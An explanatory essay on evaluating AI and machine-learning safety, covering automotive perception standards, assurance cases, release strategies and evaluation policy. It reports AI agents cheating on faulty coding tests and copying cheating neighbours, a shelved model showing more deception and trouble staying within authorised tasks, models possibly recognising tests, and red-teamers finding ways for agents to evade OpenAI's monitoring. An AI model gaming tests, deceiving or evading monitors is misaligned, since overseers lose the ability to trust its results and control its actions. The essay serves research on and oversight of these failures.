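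Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. In networks where honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated grew from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Across all the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The cheating did not always last, as all 3,055 agents followed the rules when the networks moved on to a second problem.

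These experiments don't show how often a first cheat would appear in ordinary work, because the experimenter planted it in most of them. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and 14 of the 17 experiments used a single model. The experiments are still strong evidence against assuming that an agent will behave in a group as it does alone. Luna and Claude Opus 5.5 both looked fairly honest alone, and only a test with other agents' work in view showed how different they were. Vaid recommends including other agents' work in evaluations of leading models.

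### When models outgrow the tests

Developers also test what a model can do. If it cannot carry out a dangerous task even with help, they do not need to know how often it would try. But this argument requires tests that the model fails, and developers are running out of such tests.

The research organisation METR measures a model's ability by its "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time. Task length is the time a human expert would need. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) reported an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the model could solve nearly all the tasks, and few of them were very long. If a model solves 5 of the 10 longest tasks in a test, for example, its true success rate on such tasks could be anywhere from about 19% to 81%, so the length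 at which it would fail half the time is very uncertain.

Longer tasks are expensive because people, as well as models, have to attempt them. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* gives the example of 50 new tasks of 32 hours each. Having two specialists attempt each one would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars. At the pace of recent progress, models may master the new tasks within months.

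METR added harder tasks in its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Some of the new tasks require judgement, so no program can check the answers. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR also asked the models to design new AI evaluations, which could have been a cheap way to replace tests that had become too easy, but its staff did not consider any of the designs useful.

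## How safety work is organised around these sources of failure

When tests become too easy or miss rare failures, developers need other ways to keep a system safe, and someone has to be responsible for them. A company cannot leave safety entirely to the engineers who train the network, because some failures come from outside it. Those engineers usually do not decide where the system will operate, and other people may collect the data and run the final tests.

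### Who owns which concern

Abrecht and colleagues list fourteen safety concerns and name five technical roles that have to work together on them, but they do not assign the categories of concerns to specific roles. The table shows one plausible way to do so.

| Category | Main owner | What the owner needs from others |
|---|---|---|
| Open world | System engineers, who define the operational design domain (ODD) | Reports from the field about conditions that the description left out |
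| Data | Data engineers | An ODD precise enough to plan recordings, and consistent labels |
| Network | Machine-learning engineers | Advice on which errors are dangerous, so that they can weight the loss |
| Analysis and evaluation | Test engineers | Data that nobody used in training, and a severity for each kind of error |

Safety engineers, the fifth role, have no category of their own. They combine the other teams' evidence into a safety argument for the whole vehicle. Every entry in the last column depends on another team, so each team can work carefully and still pass on a problem.

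### Where responsibilities meet

Babu, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception*, interviewed ten people at one carmaker about leakage between training and test data. All six who prepared data or built models had encountered it. One had pooled images from several vehicles and split them at random, 70% for training and 30% for validation. The other four, two system designers and two verification engineers, had never encountered leakage in their daily work. One of the designers did not consider it at all, because it arises during implementation.

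The verification engineers wanted data that covered every scenario, while the machine-learning engineers wanted to separate training and test data by place and time. These aims can conflict when a company has recorded snow at night on only one road. Putting that road in the test set leaves no such scenes for training, and splitting its frames between the two sets causes leakage. A tester who checks only coverage might accept the second option. Babu and colleagues conclude that leakage tends to emerge where teams' responsibilities and assumptions meet, even when each team follows its own established practices. The engineers caught their industrial cases in pilot projects, well before production, so the study is evidence of poor coordination but not of harm on the road.

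Coordination is harder between companies. For *Automotive Perception Software Development* (2023), Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues interviewed 19 people at three carmakers, a supplier and an annotation company. Carmakers traditionally send suppliers a specification and buy the part that meets it, but the industry has no common way to specify data or labels. One interviewee described customers' requirements as very abstract, such as never missing a single pedestrian. Another said that hundreds of annotators interpreted the same instructions differently, so the same type of object had different labels in different images. Participants in a later workshop chose inconsistent labelling as the most pressing annotation problem, and none voted for pixel precision.

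Carmakers also need to know how a supplier trained its network, because they have to show that the whole vehicle is safe. Suppliers often treat this information as intellectual property and disclose it only at joint reviews on their premises. Some of the carmakers Heyn and colleagues interviewed therefore chose suppliers they could work with closely over cheaper ones. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues more broadly that procurement can leave responsibility for avoiding harm unclear. It notes that factory owners and machine designers once both blamed injuries on workers' misuse of the machines.

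Even a clear specification goes out of date. Saeeda and Abraham (2026), in *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, interviewed 16 people from 13 companies and three research institutes. Engineers retrain models and replace sensors faster than their colleagues revise the requirements and safety evidence, which then describe an earlier system. Saeeda and Abraham attribute this backlog largely to the difference in speed, not just to negligence. One machine-learning engineer said the main requirement for an update was that any loss of performance should be justified by a more important improvement elsewhere. That rule could permit an update that makes the system detect more pedestrians overall but fewer wheelchair users, unless someone responsible for safety decides which change matters more. The interviews do not measure how often outdated requirements and safety evidence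 lead to failures.

Companies may also resist the extra work. According to *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), interview studies have found practitioners reluctant to add hazard analysis to exploratory projects without incentives, resources and support from managers. Developers who build on other companies' models may define safety more narrowly. Those interviewed for *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) took "AI safety" to mean concrete failures in their own products, such as invented answers and privacy leaks. This definition is practical for one product, but it does not specify who should check the supplier's next model.

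### Duties before and after release

Road vehicle standards spread safety work over the life of a system. Under ISO 21448, developers must validate the residual risk from unknown scenarios before release (clause 11) and then check their estimate against field data (clause 13).

Suppose a company estimates one hazardous event per million kilometres, and its fleet records 12 in the first five million. If the estimate were right and the events independent, the chance of 12 or more would be only about 0.5%. The company should therefore reject its estimate, even if nobody has been hurt. This check works only if a team is still responsible for the estimate after release and can find the events. A monitoring system that recorded half of them would probably show about six, which is close to the expected five.

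ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends this work to AI components. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, describe its lifecycle, which in outline runs as follows:

1. Engineers begin a safety argument and derive requirements for the AI system from the vehicle's safety requirements.
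2. They derive requirements for the dataset and link each one to the AI requirement it supports.
3. They build the model, look for errors that could violate a requirement, and trace their causes.
4. They test the AI system on its own, then check that it meets its safety requirements inside the larger system.
5. They monitor it in operation and respond to unacceptable risks. Any modified AI system needs approval again before it returns to use.

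Engineers can also return to earlier steps. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, explain that when a network cannot meet its requirements, engineers may have to change the surrounding system, such as by restricting its operating conditions or adding another sensor. Their example is a network that estimates how much charge remains in a car battery. A simpler monitor checks voltage and temperature, and blocks estimates that could lead to dangerous overheating. The monitor can take over the whole safety requirement only if it can intervene in every case where the network might fail, which it may be unable to do if both rely on the same faulty voltage sensor.

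Gaps between the standards can leave nobody responsible for a hazard. ISO 26262 covers deviations from the specified function. Werling and colleagues point out that it therefore addresses potholes only if somebody has specified that the car must adapt to bad road surfaces. Abbaspour and colleagues describe a car that mistakes a similar road nearby for a motorway and offers a hands-free driving feature meant for motorways. Their analysis gives this hazard the lowest rating under ISO 26262, partly because the driver remains responsible, and that rating requires no special safety measures. ISO 21448 requires an assessment of the residual risk, because the hazard could injure people and the driver may not be able to control it. A company that used the ISO 26262 rating to decide which components its safety engineers examine would miss this hazard.

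### The assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. It divides this overall claim into narrower claims and supports each with evidence such as test results. For a train, one narrower claim might be that its camera software finds the track in fog. A test score would support that claim, provided that the test images resemble what the camera would see in fog on the train's route.

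The same format can record doubts. Chen and colleagues use a framework called Assurance 2.0, which adds "defeaters", or reasons the argument might fail. In the train example, a defeater might be that the test images came from the same stretch of line as the training images. The developers then have to answer the objection with evidence or explicitly accept the remaining risk.

Including objections in an assurance case is meant to counter confirmation bias, since a team asked to argue that its product is safe will tend to look for supporting evidence. The team can still leave out the most damaging objection. Chen and colleagues note that companies sometimes write the argument after making their decisions, that people from different disciplines struggle to follow large cases, and that updating a case by hand is slow. An assurance case can therefore develop the same backlog as the requirements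 it depends on.

The University of York's AMLAS method guides developers in building the part of a safety case that concerns a machine-learning component. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) explains that, under AMLAS, this argument is meaningful only within the wider system and its operating setting. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) suggests that the method may also be useful for general-purpose AI. But the developer of a chatbot that customers can connect to a laboratory robot cannot describe every setting, so each customer would have to complete the argument for its own use, with evidence that the developer might not want to share.

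### The Landscape method on a driverless train

Schnitzer and colleagues designed their Landscape of AI Safety Concerns to supply evidence for an assurance case. A team breaks each concern down into yes-or-no requirements, then measures the system and corrects it until it meets them all.

They demonstrate this for three concerns on a driverless regional train, using a network that labels each pixel of a camera image as track or not track.

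| Concern | Requirements | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate labels | Labelling follows quality guidelines, and annotators know them | Process documents, a knowledge test |
| | Inspectors review more than a set share of the labels | An inspection report |
| | Errors in the labels change performance by no more than a set amount | A comparison of networks trained on good and bad labels |
| | People correct or remove images that software flags as probably mislabelled | Label-accuracy scores from the software |
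| Problems with synthetic data | Performance on real and synthetic images differs by no more than a set amount | Scores on both |
| | The network's internal activity on them differs by no more than a set amount | A comparison of activation patterns |
| Lack of robustness | Experts approve the argument that deliberate attacks are not relevant here | A written justification |
| | Performance stays above a threshold in each difficult condition listed for the ODD | Tests on altered images |
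| | Performance stays above a threshold on examples from a search for unknown weaknesses | Tests on those examples |

Detail matters in the labelling requirements because one annotator might mark only the metal rails, while another marks the whole track structure. Networks can often learn despite random mistakes, but they will learn a systematic difference as if it were correct. To measure the effect of labelling errors, the team trains one copy of the network on accurate labels and another on labels with deliberate errors, then tests both on accurately labelled images.

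Performance here means the number of pixels that both the network and the label mark as track, divided by the number that either marks. If the label marks 1,000 pixels and the network marks 900 of them plus 100 others, the score is 900/1,100, or 82%. The score is the same whether the missing pixels lie along the edges of the track or form a gap straight ahead. A team would also need to measure how dangerous the errors are, which is why Schnitzer and colleagues want safety engineers and railway experts to judge the results together.

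Developers generate synthetic images of railway accidents because real ones are scarce, but they can only check that synthetic images match real ones where they have real images. A match on ordinary scenes is therefore weak evidence of a match on the rare scenes for which they needed synthetic data. The researchers partly address this weakness by comparing the network's internal activity as well as its scores, but this also requires real images.

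In its robustness argument, the train project assumed that attacks with manipulated images were too unlikely to require tests. It did require tests under conditions such as sensor noise, poor light, dirt on the lens and bad weather. Since that list may be incomplete, the method also includes a search for unknown weaknesses.

The example has ten requirements, counting the two in the first row separately, and seven contain a number that Schnitzer and colleagues leave for each project to choose. They acknowledge that a project could meet every requirement and still not know the probability that the train causes harm. With this method, an auditor can see what the team has checked, at which stage and against which limit, and can question the limit.

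### What ISO/PAS 8800 leaves open

ISO/PAS 8800 has the same problem. Hodge and colleagues criticise it for specifying what developers must achieve without explaining how to verify, quantify and trace it. The standard also assumes that component targets are already set, an objection BMW's engineers raised.

For hands-off driving, Abbaspour and colleagues propose that the software should correctly judge whether the car is inside its ODD at least 99% of the time, make no more than one false classification in ten hours, and compute its confidence at least five times a second. At five computations a second, there are 180,000 in ten hours. If each counts as a classification, 99% accuracy would allow 1,800 errors, but the second limit allows only one. Either engineers must count a run of many consecutive errors as one, or the second limit makes the first redundant.

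Neither limit is derived from an acceptable level of risk. At 100 km/h, one false classification in ten hours is one per 1,000 kilometres. To meet the paper's example target of one undesired event per million kilometres, no more than one in 1,000 false classifications could lead to such an event. Whether that is realistic depends on how drivers react. Abbaspour and colleagues present their numbers as a proof of concept and propose tightening them until the measured risk meets the target. This is reasonable, but it again requires enough testing to measure a very rare event.

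The standard's flexibility is justified because a battery estimator and a pedestrian detector need different tests, and a method fixed in 2024 might already be outdated. A regulator or customer can ask a developer to justify its choice of method. But two companies can follow the same standard and provide evidence of very different strength, so compliance alone is a poor measure of how safe a product is.

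### Three ways to handle change after release

Updates make approval harder because the evidence applies to an earlier version. Car regulators, medical regulators and AI laboratories handle this in different ways.

| | Vehicle recall | Pre-approved change plan | Staged release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where | US vehicles | US medical devices that use AI | AI laboratories |
| When outsiders judge the change | Usually after a defect appears | Before the company makes it | Only if the laboratory or a law provides for it |
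| What permits the change | The manufacturer's own decision | Passing tests agreed in advance | The laboratory's own standards |
| Main weakness | People may face the hazard first | Covers only foreseen changes | Early users may differ from later ones |

American vehicle makers certify their own products and do not need the regulator's approval for each software release. If they find a safety defect, they have to report it and provide a remedy. Self-certification lets them correct faults quickly, and Waymo had updated its cars before it filed its school-bus recall. It also means the regulator judges a remedy after its release. The regulator opened its query into Waymo's update almost a year after Waymo had installed it.

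The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some changes to medical AI in advance. Congress gave it explicit authority for this in December 2022, and the agency issued final guidance for AI software two years later. In a "predetermined change control plan", a manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

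For example, a company planning to retrain its collapsed-lung detection software for a new type of scanner could commit in advance to a minimum detection rate, including among patients without a chest drain. Fixing the test before seeing the result makes it harder to choose a favourable one later. But if nobody thought to check patients without a drain separately, the retrained model could pass the test with the same flaw as before. The plan also does not help with a failure that requires a change outside its scope.

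AI laboratories can limit who uses a new model at first, both to test it and to let others prepare for it. According to *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a post on the OECD's AI policy blog, Anthropic found that its model Mythos could detect severe vulnerabilities in all major web browsers and operating systems. Anthropic gave several organisations access to the unreleased model so that they could secure their own systems.

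Releasing a model in stages also limits harm while a company corrects a failure. Suppose people have 100 million conversations a day with a model, one in a million ends in a serious failure, and the company notices one failure in five. Full release produces 100 failures a day, and release to 1% of the traffic produces one. In both cases, the company notices the problem after about five failures on average. If a correction then takes a week, about 700 more failures occur under full release and seven under staged release. This advantage disappears if the first users never ask for whatever triggers the failure. A company that publishes a model's parameters also cannot withdraw them.

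### A test result that stopped a release

Sometimes tests prevent a release. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that, according to safety chief Saachi Jain, the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks.

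Imperfect tests can still be useful, because a model that recognises a test may hide a tendency to deceive but has little reason to appear more deceptive than it is. A bad result can exaggerate the danger if the prompts are much harder than ordinary requests, but a developer can delay a release while it investigates.

The decision is weaker evidence about the models that pass. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. As with the company's earlier training against scheming, a better test result could mean that the model deceives less or that it recognises tests better. OpenAI also set the standard, ran the tests and made the decision itself. The company says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its stricter requirements are slowing releases, so the standard has a commercial cost, and a competitor without such a standard could release sooner.

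### Before release or after it

The best argument for concentrating on tests before release is that monitoring detects failures only once they happen. That may be acceptable for a badly worded answer, but not for a car entering a construction zone with people at work. Some failures also leave no time to correct them, and a monitor can miss a failure for the same reason a test did, for instance if both use the same flawed judge. A company can also delay a product more easily before customers depend on it.

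Supporters of monitoring can reply that tests before release cannot include situations nobody has thought of or conditions that do not yet exist. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) calls for a new engineering discipline that combines machine learning with systems engineering. It finds little guidance in research, standards or engineering practice on evaluating machine learning during integration, deployment and operation, a gap that more ordinary accuracy testing would not fill. It argues that systems in use need continuous evaluation.

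ISO 21448 and the OECD blog's roadmap both call for evaluation before and after release, so most of the disagreement is about where to put additional effort. The answer depends on whether operators can detect a failure early and reverse its effects. A hospital that checks a new model's warnings against its doctors' diagnoses, without showing them to the doctors, can learn from the model's mistakes at little risk to patients. A laboratory that suspects its model could help someone make a biological weapon cannot wait for field data. Driving lies between these cases, because a trained specialist can supervise the car at first but may not react in time.

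Monitoring also works only if the company responds effectively to what it finds. Waymo detected school-bus violations and corrected its software, but had further incidents. A company therefore needs to decide beforehand which findings would lead it to suspend a service and who has the authority to do so. Otherwise the people who would lose revenue may make that decision while the evidence is still uncertain.

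### Who should evaluate

Developers are well placed to test their own systems because they know how the systems were built and have logs, internal measurements and recent conversations that outsiders lack. OpenAI's simulated deployments, for instance, were more accurate with its own data than with a public collection. Developers can also test throughout training, when changes are easiest to make.

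The objection is that they have an interest in passing. They may also share a mistaken assumption with the people who designed the system. As one carmaker's employee told Heyn and colleagues, it is "not good enough to just believe what our supplier says". The roadmap on the OECD's blog recommends qualified examiners, drawing on assurance practices in financial services, while protecting companies' confidential information. It also favours standardised evaluations, which would lower costs across borders, balanced with tests for particular languages and uses. (The post gives its authors' views, not the OECD's.)

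An inspection of OpenAI shows that independent evaluators can get the access they need. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reports on three weeks that two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent testing OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents. They found several ways for an agent to evade it, and learned that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the testing began. The company has since extended monitoring to all such runs for its most capable models. But the inspection needed OpenAI's consent, and a company with more to hide could refuse.

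Governments have mostly relied on voluntary testing agreements. According to *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a US executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, and five leading American developers had already agreed to some government testing. Voluntary tests can start quickly and change as models improve. Release also doesn't depend on passing one official test, which would encourage developers to train their models for that test.

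Three proposals in the US Congress, none of them law, would go further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026). Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some unintended actions of their models.

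Mandatory approval prevents a developer from ignoring a bad result and holds competitors to the same requirement. Its value depends on whether the regulator's tests can detect dangerous failures. If they cannot, approval may give the public false confidence and delay useful products without making them safer. Evaluators inside a company could see more than an examiner who receives only the finished model, but they would need enough expertise to challenge the company's staff and enough independence to keep doing so.

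Liability gives developers a reason to look for failures that no official test covers. It works best when an injured person can show what caused the harm, which is difficult if the developer holds the logs. It also comes too late for a catastrophe whose damages exceed what the developer can pay.

Anthropic has circulated a narrower bill. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Requiring proof protects companies from arbitrary decisions. But when dangerous failures are too rare to appear in tests, the government may have no proof, and the model would stay on the market until the government found some.
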